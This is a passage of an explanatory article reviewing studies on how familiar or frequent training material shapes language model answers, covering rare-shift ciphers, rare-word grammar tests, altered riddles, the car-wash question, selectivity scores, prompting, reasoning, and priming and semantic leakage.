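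The differences between common and rare tasks mostly disappeared with o1. For example, it scored 100% when joining first letters and 99.9% when joining second letters. Such high scores could hide a remaining effect, so the researchers made two of the tasks harder. When every word in a list began with "i", o1 was substantially better at sorting the list in alphabetical order than in reverse. It decoded messages with shifts of 13 and 12 about equally well when the message was an ordinary sentence, but did better with 13 when the message was improbable.

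o1 was more accurate than GPT-4 on both probable and improbable sentences, but the effect of output probability remained large. On shift ciphers, o1 scored 92% for the most probable sentences and 47% for the least probable, while GPT-4 scored 51% and 13%. The odds of a correct answer were therefore about 13 times higher for the most probable sentences with o1, and about 7 times higher with GPT-4. With sets of 100 sentences, the difference between these ratios could be due to chance, but there is no sign that o1 was less sensitive to the probability of the answer.

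OpenAI hides o1's reasoning from users but reports how many tokens it used. On all four tasks in which McCoy and colleagues varied the probability of the answer, o1 tended to use more tokens when the correct answer was improbable. It also used far more for the rare cipher and for second-letter acronyms than for the common versions, although its accuracy was nearly the same. (One caption in the paper has this reversed, but the abstract and main text both have the rare versions using more.) Rarity can therefore increase token use even when it barely affects accuracy. The other three pairs of tasks showed almost no difference in tokens.

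McCoy and colleagues suggest two reasons why the effect persists in o1. A reasoning model still writes its steps by predicting tokens, so probable text may have an advantage at every step. The model may also be more likely to follow lines of reasoning that end in a plausible sentence. McCoy and colleagues could not test either explanation. Also, o1 probably differs from GPT-4 in more than its training for reasoning.

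In *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?*, Nguyen, Shojaee and colleagues (2026) isolated one effect of such training in two small models of about 0.5 billion and 1 billion weights. They fine-tuned the models on worked solutions to a path-finding puzzle. Each solution chose the correct branch at a fork without giving a reason. As training continued, the models became more likely to succeed on a single attempt, but their chance of at least one success in many attempts rose and then fell. They also became highly confident in both wrong and right branches. The decline did not occur when the solutions ran backwards from the target, which removed the choice of branch.

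These experiments suggest that training on reasoning can make a model stick more firmly to one approach, though they did not compare common tasks with rare ones. If that approach suits only the common version of a task, asking the model to try again may not help much with a rare version.

### Tests on newer models

No one appears to have published a repeat of McCoy and colleagues' full set of tests on models released in 2025 or 2026. The closest match is *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (Musawi and Lu, 2025), which tested GPT-4o on shift ciphers in December 2024, using 25 texts of English words and 25 of nonsense words. The table shows GPT-4o's accuracy with a simple prompt and no solved examples.

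| Task | Shift of 3 | Shift of 6 | Shift of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decode into English words | 100% | 80% | 68% |
| Decode into nonsense words | 28% | 40% | 32% |
| Encode English words | 64% | 0% | 0% |
| Encode nonsense words | 4% | 0% | 4% |

GPT-4o was much better than GPT-4 at decoding rare shifts into English. When decoding, it wrote out how each letter changed and got most of the rare-shift texts right. It gave only the final answer when encoding, and got all of the rare-shift texts wrong.

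Musawi and Lu conclude that GPT-4o did better on the common shift of 3 for every type of text. The figures support this for English words but not for nonsense words. Musawi and Lu also suggest that GPT-4o had memorized the coded forms of particular English words, which would explain why the advantage disappeared with nonsense words.

In another test, the prompt asked for a table of letter substitutions followed by the answer. All of GPT-4o's usable tables were correct, but when the shift was rare, it usually failed to apply the rule to a whole text. For English words, it got only 10% of the answers right with a shift of 6 and 2% with a shift of 9.

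Programming languages allow a similar comparison on more recent systems. *EsoLang-Bench* (2026) tests models in five languages that hardly anyone uses. In May 2026, the code-sharing site GitHub listed 684,596 projects tagged as Python, but 2,028 tagged as Brainfuck and 11 as Shakespeare, two of the five languages. The problems would suit an introductory course, and models solve nearly all of them when they can answer in Python or JavaScript.

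Most of the difficulty must therefore come from the language, but its rarity may not be the only reason. Even a simple Brainfuck program takes many tiny steps, so writing one would be laborious even for someone who knew the language well. One way around this is metaprogramming, the strategy named in the title of *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (2026). Metaprogramming is writing programs that produce other programs, so a model that can write a generator in Python turns part of a rare task into a common one. McCoy and colleagues likewise found, in informal tests, that a version of GPT-4 that could run code did much better on their tasks.

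### Grammar with rare words

The strongest evidence that models can apply a rule to rare material comes from grammar. White and Arase rebuilt 67 existing grammatical tests using common, rare and very rare words, with 1,000 sentence pairs per test at each level of rarity. Each pair contains a grammatical sentence and an ungrammatical version, such as "This taxonomy alters these dealerships" and "This taxonomy alters this dealerships". A base model gets the pair right if it assigns the grammatical sentence a higher probability.

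From the most common words to the rarest, the average log-probability per word fell by 2.58, which makes each word about 13 times less probable if the logarithms are natural. Accuracy fell by only 0.6 to 2.6 percentage points in the seven base models. Both results can hold because both sentences in a pair contain rare words. "Dealerships" lowers the probability of both versions, so most of its effect cancels out in the comparison, and the model can still give a higher probability to the version with "these" than to the one with "this".

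The models had probably not memorized the combinations of words either. White and Arase looked up related pairs of words, such as a verb and its object, in a large corpus of American English. The corpus lacked 9.3% of the pairs in the original tests and 86.3% of those in the tests with very rare words. Yet the base models' average accuracy was only 3.7 points lower on the tests with very rare words, and part of that drop came from rebuilding the tests rather than from the rare words.

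The losses were concentrated in tests that require information about a particular word. To choose "Splicers weren't readjusted" over "Splicers weren't flounced", a model must have learned that people can readjust something but normally can't flounce something. Both verbs end in "-ed", so the ending doesn't help. Similarly, the choice between "himself" and "herself" may depend on the model having learned that a bhikkhuni is a woman. Average accuracy fell by 14.1 points from 79.9% on one test of passive verbs, and by 7.5 points from 97.4% on a test of whether words like "herself" match the gender of the noun.

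By contrast, a plural "-s" is visible on a noun the model has hardly ever seen, so the rule for "this" and "these" still applies. In the tests of word forms and agreement, the median change was a gain of 0.4 points. Rare words helped in some cases, apparently because common words can form misleading combinations. For example, in "Some title that switches Carol hosted itself", the nearby name "Carol" makes "herself" seem plausible, although the pronoun refers to the title.

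People had trouble with many of the same items. Three native speakers judged 720 pairs, including some from eight tests on which the models had declined. On those eight, the speakers' accuracy fell from 97.7% with common words to 87.7% with very rare ones, excluding cases they could not decide. The undecided share rose from 15.6% to 32.5%, often because they did not know a word. On three tests where the models had been stable, the speakers' accuracy stayed near 98%. Excluding items that most of the speakers did not support reduced the models' decline on the eight tests from 6.7 to 4.2 points, so unclear items account for some of that decline.

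The size of the overall effect also depends on the test method. When White and Arase asked models whether each sentence was acceptable and compared the probabilities of "Yes", accuracy fell by 1.2 to 4.5 points, excluding one model that was close to guessing. This method suits assistants better. The post-trained Gemma 4 31B averaged 88.3% with the question, but 58.9% when the researchers compared sentence probabilities.

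These results are consistent with the cipher experiments, because the prior affects the two kinds of test differently. In the grammar tests, the right and wrong answers contain almost the same words, so their prior probabilities are similar. A model decoding "owl" must choose it over "own", which is far more probable in that sentence. It also has to produce every word itself, and one error makes the whole answer wrong. Rare material seems to do little harm when a visible rule determines which of several equally unusual answers is correct. It seems to do more harm when the task requires knowledge of a particular item or when a wrong answer is more common than the correct one.

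### Whether retrieval closes the gap

If a model knows too little about a rare word, examples of its use might help. Liu and Kim (2026), in *Does Episodic Memory Help Close the Lexical Frequency Gap*, tested this with two versions of GPT-2, a much older and smaller model than those in White and Arase's study. They stored examples from training text, each linking a context to the token that followed it. For each prediction, the system found the 16 most similar contexts and combined the tokens that followed them with the model's own prediction:

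p = 0.25 p<sub>retrieved</sub> + 0.75 p<sub>model</sub>.

The table gives the results for the larger model, which has 1.5 billion weights. A random choice would score 50%.

| Type of grammar test | Common words, without and with retrieval | Rare words, without and with retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement of subject and verb | 96% → 95% | 71% → 83% |
| Questions with words such as "who" | 93% → 93% | 69% → 74% |
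| Relative clauses | 89% → 95% | 41% → 70% |

Retrieval helped most with rare words. It narrowed the gap between common and rare words on every test but never closed it. For relative clauses, the gap fell from 48 to 25 points. A gap also remained on every test for the smaller model, which was trained on 50 million words, including speech to children.

Liu and Kim's original gaps are far larger than those White and Arase found. One likely reason is GPT-2's age and size. Another is that Liu and Kim sorted existing test sentences by word frequency, while White and Arase generated matching sets, so Liu and Kim's sentences with rare words may also have been harder in other ways.

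Retrieving examples with similar meanings usually left accuracy unchanged or lowered it, while retrieving examples with the same grammatical structure helped, even when the system picked among them at random. A search tool that looks only for related topics could therefore supply a missing fact about a rare word but do little to reduce errors caused by the sentence's structure.

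## Familiar questions with one detail changed

Fascendini and colleagues rewrote 30 riddles from the internet so that a plain reading gives the answer, as in the altered cowboy riddle. They borrowed the idea from a study in which vision models reported optical illusions in altered pictures that contained none.

### Riddles without the trick

In one of the original riddles, two fathers and two sons catch three fish and take one each, because the group is a grandfather, his son and his grandson. In the altered version they catch four fish, so there are four people. Each of the nine models answered all 60 riddles ten times. One hundred adults also answered six riddles each, on paper and with no time limit.

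| | Real riddles | Altered riddles |
|---|---|---|
| Nine models (average) | 84.9% | 50.7% |
| People | 50.5% | 80.5% |

In 90.8% of the models' errors on altered riddles, the model looked for a trick, such as a pun or an unusual meaning. This figure includes any trick, not only the one from the original riddle, so it doesn't measure how often the models repeated the familiar answer.

To find out which riddles the models had memorized, the researchers gave them the first 40% of each real riddle and asked them to continue it word for word. All nine models completed the echo riddle ("I speak without a mouth and hear without ears") almost exactly, but there were others that none of them could complete.

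| Model | Riddles recalled almost word for word | Accuracy on real riddles | Accuracy on altered riddles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 43% | 97.7% | 34.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43% | 96.0% | 86.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | 94.3% | 47.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 30% | 86.0% | 43.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 30% | 78.0% | 39.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 27% | 89.3% | 46.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10% | 74.8% | 57.4% |
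| Llama 3.3 70B | 10% | 73.4% | 50.4% |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 3% | 73.5% | 50.7% |

The three models that recalled the fewest riddles did better on the altered ones than every other model except Gemini 3.1 Pro. The pattern also held for individual riddles. When a model's recall of a riddle was one standard deviation better, its odds of a correct answer were 43% higher on the real version and 24% lower on the altered one. A model that would otherwise get 50% of the altered riddles right would then get about 43% right. The analysis allowed for differences in riddle difficulty and overall model ability.

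This is the study's best evidence that training frequency has an effect, because a model is more likely to memorize text that appears many times in its training data. But the effect is modest, and recall measures frequency only indirectly.

A model can memorize a riddle without being misled by it. Gemini 3.1 Pro recalled as many riddles as Claude Opus 4.6 but was more than twice as accurate on the altered ones. Fascendini and colleagues do not explain why. They report that none of the responses used extended reasoning, but they describe switching it off only for Qwen3.5. They left the other models at their default settings, so Gemini 3.1 Pro may have done some reasoning before it answered. However, Gemini 2.5 Pro ran under the same conditions and scored only 47%.

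### Logic puzzles and a reversed Monty Hall problem

In *Phantom Recall*, Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues (2025) altered 25 well-known logic puzzles to make 149 variants with different answers. They use "phantom recall" to mean a model confidently repeating a memorized solution that no longer fits. The tested models were nearly perfect on the original puzzles. The six commercial models, all versions released between October 2024 and May 2025, scored between 29.5% (GPT-4o) and 59.7% (OpenAI's reasoning model o3) on the variants. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 58.4% and Claude Sonnet 4 scored 54.4%.

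Some of the variants are hard for other reasons. In one, a dog crosses a river without using the bridge or getting its fur wet. The familiar answer is that the river is frozen, but the variant adds that the day is hot, and the intended answer seems to be that the dog is bald. A solver who rejects the frozen river still has to think of that answer. The altered riddles in the previous study are better evidence because the changes made them easier.

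The open models' scores are also hard to explain. Qwen 2.5 7B, a small model, got 49.7% of the variants right, 20 points more than GPT-4o, while the other four open models scored only 22–32%. Remembering fewer puzzles might help a model here, but that may not explain why Qwen did so much better than the other four. An automatic grader scored the open models, while people graded the commercial ones, so the two sets of results may not be comparable.

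In the Monty Hall problem, a prize is behind one of three doors. A contestant picks a door, and the host, who knows where the prize is, opens another door that doesn't hide it. Switching to the remaining door wins two times out of three, because the first choice is wrong that often. In *How Reliable Are LLMs When It Comes to Playing Dice?*, Avena, Bet and Busoni (2026) wrote a version in which staying is better. Two doors hide sheep and the third hides a car, but the contestant wants one particular sheep, which is valuable. The host, who doesn't know that this sheep is special, opens another door that hides a sheep, choosing at random if both do, and reveals the ordinary one.

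The contestant's first choice was equally likely to be any of the three:

- **The valuable sheep.** The host has to reveal the ordinary sheep, so this case has a probability of 1/3.
- **The car.** The host picks one of the two sheep at random and reveals the ordinary one half of the time, so this case has a probability of 1/6.
- **The ordinary sheep.** The host would have had to reveal the valuable one, so this case is impossible.

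The chance that the valuable sheep is behind the first door is therefore (1/3)/(1/3 + 1/6) = 2/3, and the contestant should not switch. Avena and colleagues tested eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1, each with and without extended reasoning. Several still advised switching, but they do not say how many. This version changes far more than one detail and takes some work to solve, so without the counts the result is only suggestive.

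Accuracy fell by more than 20% on average when other famous probability problems were given a different story but kept the same underlying structure. Recognising a problem seems to help models when its usual solution still applies and to hurt them when it doesn't, which matches the findings on recall of riddles.

### The car-wash question

In February 2026, a user of the social network Mastodon asked four chat assistants whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. The user wanted to wash a car, so the car had to be there, but all four assistants recommended walking. *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (Jo, 2026) reports that the question spread quickly and drew 943 comments on the forum Hacker News. The company Opper AI then tried the question on 53 models, and only five answered correctly across repeated trials.

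Walking is usually good advice for a short trip, so "walk" is the familiar answer. It is wrong here because the purpose of the trip requires taking the car. The question never states this requirement, which makes it harder in one respect than the altered cowboy riddle.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, measured how models weigh the distance against the purpose. They took seven open models from the Qwen and GPT-OSS families and compared the probabilities of the two answers directly after the question, without letting the models write out any reasoning. Their score is a log-odds:

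s = log p(walk) − log p(drive).

A positive score favours walking. The researchers varied the distance from 10 metres to 100 kilometres for both the car wash and a coffee shop, where walking makes sense if the shop is close.

The car-wash and coffee-shop scores both fell as the distance grew, and their curves had much the same shape, though the car-wash curve was lower. If the need to bring the car determined the answer, the car-wash score would be negative at every distance, however strongly the model preferred walking to the coffee shop, and Li and colleagues would expect its curve to be flat. The table shows results for four of the models.

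| Model | Coffee shop at 10 m | Car wash at 10 m | Shortest tested distance at which it preferred driving to the car wash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | +26.7 | +12.8 | 1 km |
| Qwen3-32B | +8.4 | +4.9 | 2 km |
| GPT-OSS-20B | +4.6 | +2.7 | 3 km |
| GPT-OSS-120B | +0.9 | −2.1 | 10 m |

Read as a natural logarithm, Qwen3-32B's score for the coffee shop corresponds to odds of about 4,400 to 1 in favour of walking. Changing the destination and purpose reduced those odds to about 134 to 1, a 33-fold drop that was still far too small to reverse the model's answer.

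Under Bayes' rule, we would expect a parallel shift if the model treated the purpose as one more piece of evidence but gave it too little weight. The purpose should outweigh any preference for walking, however short the walk, because the car has to be at the car wash to be washed.

GPT-OSS-120B gave the right answer at every distance, but mainly because it had only a weak preference for walking. It favoured walking to a coffee shop 10 metres away by only about 2.5 to 1, so a shift similar to Qwen3-32B's was enough to change the answer. If we had only its answer to the original question, we might conclude that it reasons about the car and the other models don't.

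The shift varies with distance in at least one model. For Qwen3-4B, the gap between the two curves was 13.9 at 10 metres but averaged 10.1 over all distances. Li and colleagues report correlations of at least 0.80 between the curves, but two curves can be highly correlated even if one is much steeper. The results are good evidence that the need for the car did not determine the answer, but weaker evidence that it always subtracted the same amount.

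To find out how common such errors are, Li and colleagues also wrote 500 prompts and gave them to 14 models, this time letting the models answer in full. Many of the prompts have an unstated requirement that conflicts with a tempting cue, such as a short distance or a low price. The models averaged 61.5% when something had to be at the destination, like the car at the car wash, and 82–93% for other requirements, such as that a business must offer the service. On prompts like the car-wash one, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 91.1%, GPT-5.4 scored 60.6% and Llama 4 Scout scored 29.4%.

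Models were also less accurate when the cue was stronger. In 19 scenarios that came in several versions, average accuracy was 70% with a strong cue and 84% with a weak one. In the car wash scenario, for example, the distance was 50 metres in one version and about two miles in another.

*BrainBench* (Tang, 2026) found similar errors in eight Claude and GPT models. In one question, a boat needs fixing at a repair dock 100 metres along the shore, and the model must choose whether to walk or sail there. The models averaged 40% correct on five questions of this type, and GPT-4o got all of them wrong.

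### When the constraint is removed

A model that says "drive" may have taken the need for the car into account, or it may treat driving as the safe answer. To tell these two explanations apart, we can ask about a trip to the same car wash to buy a gift card. Walking is the sensible choice for that trip, so a model that always says "drive" gets it wrong.

Li and colleagues use this kind of matched pair to define a model's selectivity:

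S = p<sub>A</sub> − p<sub>R</sub>.

Selectivity is p<sub>A</sub> − p<sub>R</sub>, where p<sub>A</sub> is the probability that the model chooses the more demanding option when the constraint is active, and p<sub>R</sub> is the probability that it chooses the same option when the constraint has been removed. If a model recommends driving in 90% of its answers when the car needs washing and in 30% when the user wants a gift card, its selectivity is 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6. A model that always recommends driving is right every time the car needs washing, but its selectivity is 1 − 1 = 0.

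They wrote 100 such pairs, changing only a few words in each. In one, replacing a couch with a lamp removes the constraint. Human raters judged every version, and a pair was eligible only if at least four of five agreed on the best action for each version. Ten models then answered each question seven times in July 2026. The table shows five of the models.

| | Demanding option, constraint active | Demanding option, constraint removed | Selectivity |
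|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 12% | 0.88 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99% | 17% | 0.83 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18% | 0.82 |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 31% | 0.61 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 39% | 0.41 |
| Human raters | 96% | 10% | 0.87 |

All ten models applied an absent constraint in 12–39% of their answers, and each did this more often than it missed a constraint that was present. Claude Opus 4.6 had a perfect score on the active questions, but it usually chose the demanding option in both versions of 19 pairs. It would rank first of the ten models on the active questions alone, but it ranked fourth on selectivity.

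The raters also erred more often in this direction, choosing the demanding option in about 10% of cases where it wasn't needed and missing it in about 4% of cases where it was. Their score is probably too high, because the researchers used the same ratings to select the pairs. People therefore also apply constraints that aren't there, and most of the models differ from them in how often they do it.

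Car-wash-type questions remained the hardest when the constraint was active. The ten models averaged 73% on them, compared with 92–100% on the other types. Only 47% of GPT-5.4's answers were correct, but Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were correct every time. Leading models no longer all share this weakness, at least when they choose between two stated options.

### Prompts that seem to help

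Several researchers have tried to fix these errors by changing the prompt. Jo gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the car-wash question 20 times under each of six conditions. With the question alone, the model never answered correctly. Telling it that the user's car was parked in the driveway, along with other facts about the user, raised the score to 30%. Asking it to describe the situation, task, action and result in that order, without adding any facts, raised the score to 85%.

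How the model stated the task seems to have made the difference. In all 17 correct answers, it had written that the task was to get the car to the car wash, while in the three wrong answers it had focused on the person. Once the model has written that the car must get there, it predicts the answer from text that includes this requirement.

It also matters whether the model reasons before it states its conclusion. In *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning*, Jo (2026) placed the same four steps inside a longer prompt from a commercial interview-coaching product. With extended reasoning off, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right in all 100 trials with the short prompt, but in none of 20 trials with one version of the long prompt and 6 of 20 with another. The long prompt encouraged the model to begin with its conclusion. In one reply, it recommended walking and then wrote an analysis that correctly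 identified the need for the car. The study did not test Sonnet 4.6 without the four steps, so we can't tell how much they contributed to its perfect score.

Both studies asked only about washing the car, never about a gift card. A prompt that makes a model more cautious about everything raises accuracy on questions where a constraint applies but lowers it where none does, so testing only the first kind would make the prompt appear to fix the errors.

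Li and colleagues tried three prompts on four models, asking them to think step by step, to list the conditions for reaching the goal, or to break the goal into steps. Only one of the 12 combinations produced a statistically significant gain in selectivity, a small one of 0.04 when DeepSeek R1 was asked to break the goal into steps. Listing conditions made GPT-5.4 slightly less selective. It missed no more constraints than before, but it applied absent ones about five percentage points more often.

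On the earlier set of 500 prompts, listing conditions had seemed to work. The share of questions that GPT-5.4 answered correctly in all ten attempts rose from 65.8% to 74.8%. Llama 4 Scout's share rose from 51.2% to 57.8% overall, but it fell from 66.9% to 57.0% on questions with an active constraint, which the prompt was meant to help with. GPT-5.4 improved on questions both with and without the constraint, so greater caution doesn't explain its gain. The two test sets also differ in format and scoring, and Li and colleagues could not identify a single reason why their results disagree.

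Another prompt asked the models to imagine that the most obvious resource or place in the question was unavailable. With this prompt, DeepSeek R1 applied absent constraints 31 percentage points more often, while its accuracy on active ones barely changed. Some of the models had little room to improve. Claude Opus 4.6 already had a perfect score on the active questions, so a prompt could raise its selectivity only by making it less cautious.

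Automatic grading can distort the results in a similar way. When Li and colleagues told a GPT-5.4 grader about the constraint, it marked 95 of 96 correct answers wrong on questions where the constraint no longer applied. When they gave it only the question and the correct answer, it made no mistakes.

Mukhopadhyay and colleagues told five open models not to use outside knowledge or make assumptions about missing information. Accuracy on the altered puzzles rose by 4.7 to 10.1 percentage points, but the best model still reached only 56.4%, and the other four got most of them wrong.

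### Tests with extended reasoning

Tang compared the same models with extended reasoning on and off. Across all 100 questions, extended reasoning raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 77.3% to 80.3% and GPT-5.4's from 70.7% to 74.0%. Scores rose by 20 points or more on some types of question and fell by as much on others. But the reported percentages imply only 15 responses for each type, so a 20-point change is three responses and could easily be due to chance.

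Reasoning helped more on probability problems. Avena and colleagues tested eight models on 20 problems with counterintuitive answers and found that reasoning improved the performance of all but Mistral Large 3. GPT-5.4 scored highest, at 84% with reasoning on. A model can calculate the answer to a probability problem step by step, but in the car-wash question it first has to identify an unstated requirement. This may be why the gains differ, although the two studies used different models and questions.

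Mukhopadhyay and colleagues also compare "thinking" and "non-thinking" ChatGPT, which scored 59.7% and 29.5%. These scores come from two different models, o3 and GPT-4o, so the 30-point gap is not the effect of reasoning alone. Still, o3 solved 48 puzzles that GPT-4o got wrong and failed on only three that GPT-4o solved. Like o1 on ciphers, o3 made fewer errors but did not eliminate them. It got 60 of the 149 variants wrong.

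The ten models in the selectivity test ran at their default reasoning settings. DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, was the second most selective at 0.84. But Li and colleagues did not vary the amount of reasoning, so their results do not show whether more reasoning would make a model more selective.

### Other explanations for the errors

None of these studies counted how often a riddle or piece of advice occurs in the training text, so the evidence that training frequency explains the errors is indirect. Several other explanations also deserve attention.

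**Expecting a trick.** Hardly anyone would ask how a cowboy could arrive on Sunday, stay one night and leave on Monday unless there was a catch, so it is reasonable to infer that the person asking has one in mind. Fascendini and colleagues consider the objection that expecting a trick is rational if riddle-like questions in the training text nearly always contain one. They reply that the model still fails to check whether the question needs a trick. This seems right, since people who saw the same wording answered correctly 80.5% of the time.

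Training frequency could also lead a model to expect tricks, through a common type of question rather than one memorized answer. That expectation should cause errors on any question that sounds like a riddle, including newly invented ones, whereas a memorized answer should do most harm on altered copies of well-memorized riddles. The results on recall suggest that memorized answers are at least part of the cause, but they don't rule out a general expectation of tricks. That expectation can't explain the car-wash error, because a model expecting a trick would be more likely to notice that the car has to come too.

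A model could plausibly take a change from Sunday to Monday for a mistake in retelling the riddle and correct it. This is less plausible for the altered echo riddle, which describes something with a mouth, ears and a body, because every clause differs from the original. The explanation doesn't obviously apply to the car wash question, which contains nothing to correct. Researchers could test it by telling the model that the wording is exact.

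Ambiguous wording can't fully explain these errors. In the riddle study, accepting every logically valid answer instead of scoring strictly narrowed the gap between real and altered riddles only slightly, and the gap remained significant for all nine models. Ambiguity is more of a concern for the everyday questions. Li and colleagues dropped 41 of their 141 candidate scenarios, mostly because those scenarios failed checks by human raters. The original car-wash scenario was apparently among the failures, although the paper does not say which check it failed. Models did poorly on other questions of that type even when the raters agreed on the answer.

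**A cautious default.** Developers may have trained assistants to prefer the safe option, which would explain why assistants apply absent constraints. But a cautious model should answer "drive" to the car-wash question, and most models answered "walk". Models also applied absent constraints at similar rates for every type of requirement, whereas most of the constraints they missed were of the car-wash type. A model could have both a preference for walking short distances and a general tendency towards caution, with the wording determining which one prevails.

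Training frequency could explain both tendencies if the training text contains many examples of each kind of advice, but an explanation this flexible is hard to test. The car-wash question may provide a better test because it is now famous. If later models learn from the many pages that discuss it, "drive" will become the familiar answer and the gift-card version will be the unusual one. If the frequency explanation is right, these models will wrongly recommend driving to buy a gift card, and will do so more often for a car wash than for a less famous errand. Li and colleagues acknowledge that exposure to the viral question may already have raised some scores on active constraints.

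### What the human results show

People also rely on habits when they solve riddles. In the riddle study, 57.6% of their errors on real riddles came from taking the question literally when the answer depended on a trick. Their usual approach happens to suit the altered riddles, just as the models' approach suits the real ones. People's higher scores on altered riddles therefore do not show that they reason without matching patterns.

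People changed their approach for altered riddles more than the models did. People looked for a trick in 63.3% of real riddles and 11.6% of altered ones, while the models did so in 82.7% and 49.7%. Gemini 3.1 Pro is again an exception. Its estimated rates were 97.6% and 3.4%, so it adapted more than people did.

An important limitation of the comparison is that most of the participants had never learned the familiar answers, whereas the models had memorized many of them. Only eight of the 600 responses came from people who already knew a riddle, and Fascendini and colleagues excluded those. Someone who has heard the riddle of the two fathers and two sons many times might also answer "three people" without noticing that there are now four fish. To find out whether people and models make the same kind of error, researchers would need to teach people the original riddles and later test them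 on the altered ones.

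## How earlier words in a prompt prime the answer

Psychologists studied priming in people long before language models existed. Researchers now use the same experimental designs on models and compare the results with those from people.

### Priming in people

*Facilitation in Recognizing Pairs of Words* (Meyer and Schvaneveldt, 1971) reports the best-known experiment on word priming. Twelve high-school students saw two strings of letters, one above the other, and pressed a key to report whether both were words. Some pairs were associated, such as "nurse" and "doctor" or "bread" and "butter". The researchers made the unassociated pairs by swapping partners, as in "nurse" and "butter", so the same words appeared in both conditions. On average, the students took 855 milliseconds to answer "yes" to associated pairs and 940 milliseconds to unassociated ones. Error rates, at 6.3% and 8.7%, did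 not differ significantly.

In most later experiments, one word (the prime) comes first and participants judge only the word that follows it (the target). The effect can then be much smaller. In one experiment in *Revisiting novel word semantic priming*, people recognised a word in 526 milliseconds after a related prime and 533 milliseconds after an unrelated one. So 85 milliseconds is not a typical figure for all semantic priming, though the tasks are too different for this to show that the original result was exaggerated.

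Priming also affects the grammatical structure of what people say. *The role of explicit memory in syntactic persistence* describes how Kathryn Bock first demonstrated this in 1986, in an experiment disguised as a memory test. Speakers heard a sentence and later described a picture. After a passive sentence, they were more likely to describe the picture in the passive, as in "The church is being struck by lightning" instead of "The lightning is striking the church". Later studies found that this structural priming is stronger when the two sentences share a verb.

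Rare structures prime more strongly than common ones, which psychologists call the inverse frequency effect. For example, "gave" usually appears in sentences like "The girl gave the boy the ball", so the less usual "The girl gave the ball to the boy" influences the sentences that follow more. One influential theory, described in *Do Language Models Exhibit Human-like Structural Priming Effects?* (Jumelet, Zuidema and Sinclair, 2024), is that listeners learn from prediction errors, and a surprising sentence changes their expectations more because it produces a larger error.

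### Structural priming in language models

A language model assigns a probability to any sentence, so researchers can measure priming without waiting for the model to produce one. Sinclair, Jumelet and colleagues (2021), in *Structural Persistence in Language Models*, defined the priming effect for a structure X as

log P(T<sub>X</sub> | P<sub>X</sub>) − log P(T<sub>X</sub> | P<sub>Y</sub>).

Here T<sub>X</sub> is a target sentence with structure X, P<sub>X</sub> is a prime with the same structure, and P<sub>Y</sub> is a prime with the same meaning as P<sub>X</sub> but a different structure. For the target "The professor sent the tea to the band", for example, P<sub>X</sub> could be "A pilot bought a pie for an attorney" and P<sub>Y</sub> could be "A pilot bought an attorney a pie". P<sub>X</sub> matches the target's structure but shares no words with it. The effect is positive if the target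 is more probable after P<sub>X</sub> than after P<sub>Y</sub>.

Sinclair and colleagues tested 11 models from the GPT-2, DialoGPT and GPT-Neo families, all released by 2021. Most showed positive priming effects for at least some structures. In the large version of GPT-2, a matching prime made the target more probable in 81% of cases for passive sentences but only 60.5% for active ones, where 50% would mean no effect. Priming grew steadily as the number of matching primes increased from one to five, and weakened when other sentences came between the prime and the target.

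Jumelet and colleagues repeated the test on GPT-2 and seven models from 2023 with about 7 billion weights each, including versions of Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral. They found an inverse frequency effect, meaning that a prime raised the probability of a matching target more when the model gave the prime itself a lower probability. A verb also primed more strongly when it appeared in the structure that the model gave a lower probability for that verb.

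A model's weights do not change while it reads a prompt, so this can't be learning from prediction errors in the usual sense. Jumelet and colleagues suggest that the models picked up the pattern from human text. If people repeat rare structures more than usual after meeting them, their writing will contain that pattern, and a model trained to predict it can learn the pattern too. Jumelet and colleagues acknowledge that ruling out other explanations would require an experiment with controlled training text.

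In other respects, the models differed from people. Repeating function words such as "to" and "the" greatly increased priming in the models, whereas studies of people have found that structural priming doesn't depend on such repetition. In most of the models, the form "gave the boy the ball" primed itself well, but "gave the ball to the boy" often did not, and only 26–38% of the test sentences showed positive priming in both directions. People usually show priming for both forms, with a stronger effect for "gave the ball to the boy".

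Structural priming rarely makes an answer wrong. Repeating a structure may even be a good prediction, since people do it too. Priming is relevant here because a prompt's influence depends partly on how often its material appeared in the training data, and rarer material can have more influence.

### Irrelevant words that steer the answer

Earlier words can do more harm when they prime the answer through their meaning. In *Does Liking Yellow Imply Driving a School Bus?*, Gonen, Blevins and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4o the prompt "He likes yellow. He works as a", and it continued with "school bus driver". When told that a man likes koalas, the model gave his favourite food as eucalyptus leaves. The researchers call this semantic leakage.

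Researchers measured how often an irrelevant idea in a prompt leaks into the answer. They wrote 109 prompts, such as "He likes koalas. His favorite food is", and paired each with a control that left out the irrelevant idea, such as "His favorite food is". The leak rate is the percentage of cases in which the answer to the full prompt is closer in meaning to the irrelevant idea than the control answer is, with ties counting as half. If the idea had no effect, the leak rate should be about 50%. GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o and ten versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3 scored between 61% and 86%.

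The rate depends heavily on how software measures similarity of meaning. GPT-4's rate was 61% with one method and 84% with another. Two people who did not know the purpose of the study also compared Llama 3 70B's answers, and judged the full prompt's answer closer than the control answer in 66.7% of cases. This confirms the effect, though the rate is slightly lower than the 71–77% from the automatic methods.

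It is less clear whether leakage is an error. These prompts give no correct answer for a person's favourite food, and a reader might reasonably assume that a writer who mentions yellow and then a job means to connect them. *Scaling Down Semantic Leakage* (2025) similarly suggests that leakage may help keep text coherent. Gonen and colleagues define leakage as a stronger association than natural text would contain, but their control prompts measure only the effect of adding the idea. They did not ask people to complete the same prompts, so we can't tell how much more the models leaked than a human writer would.

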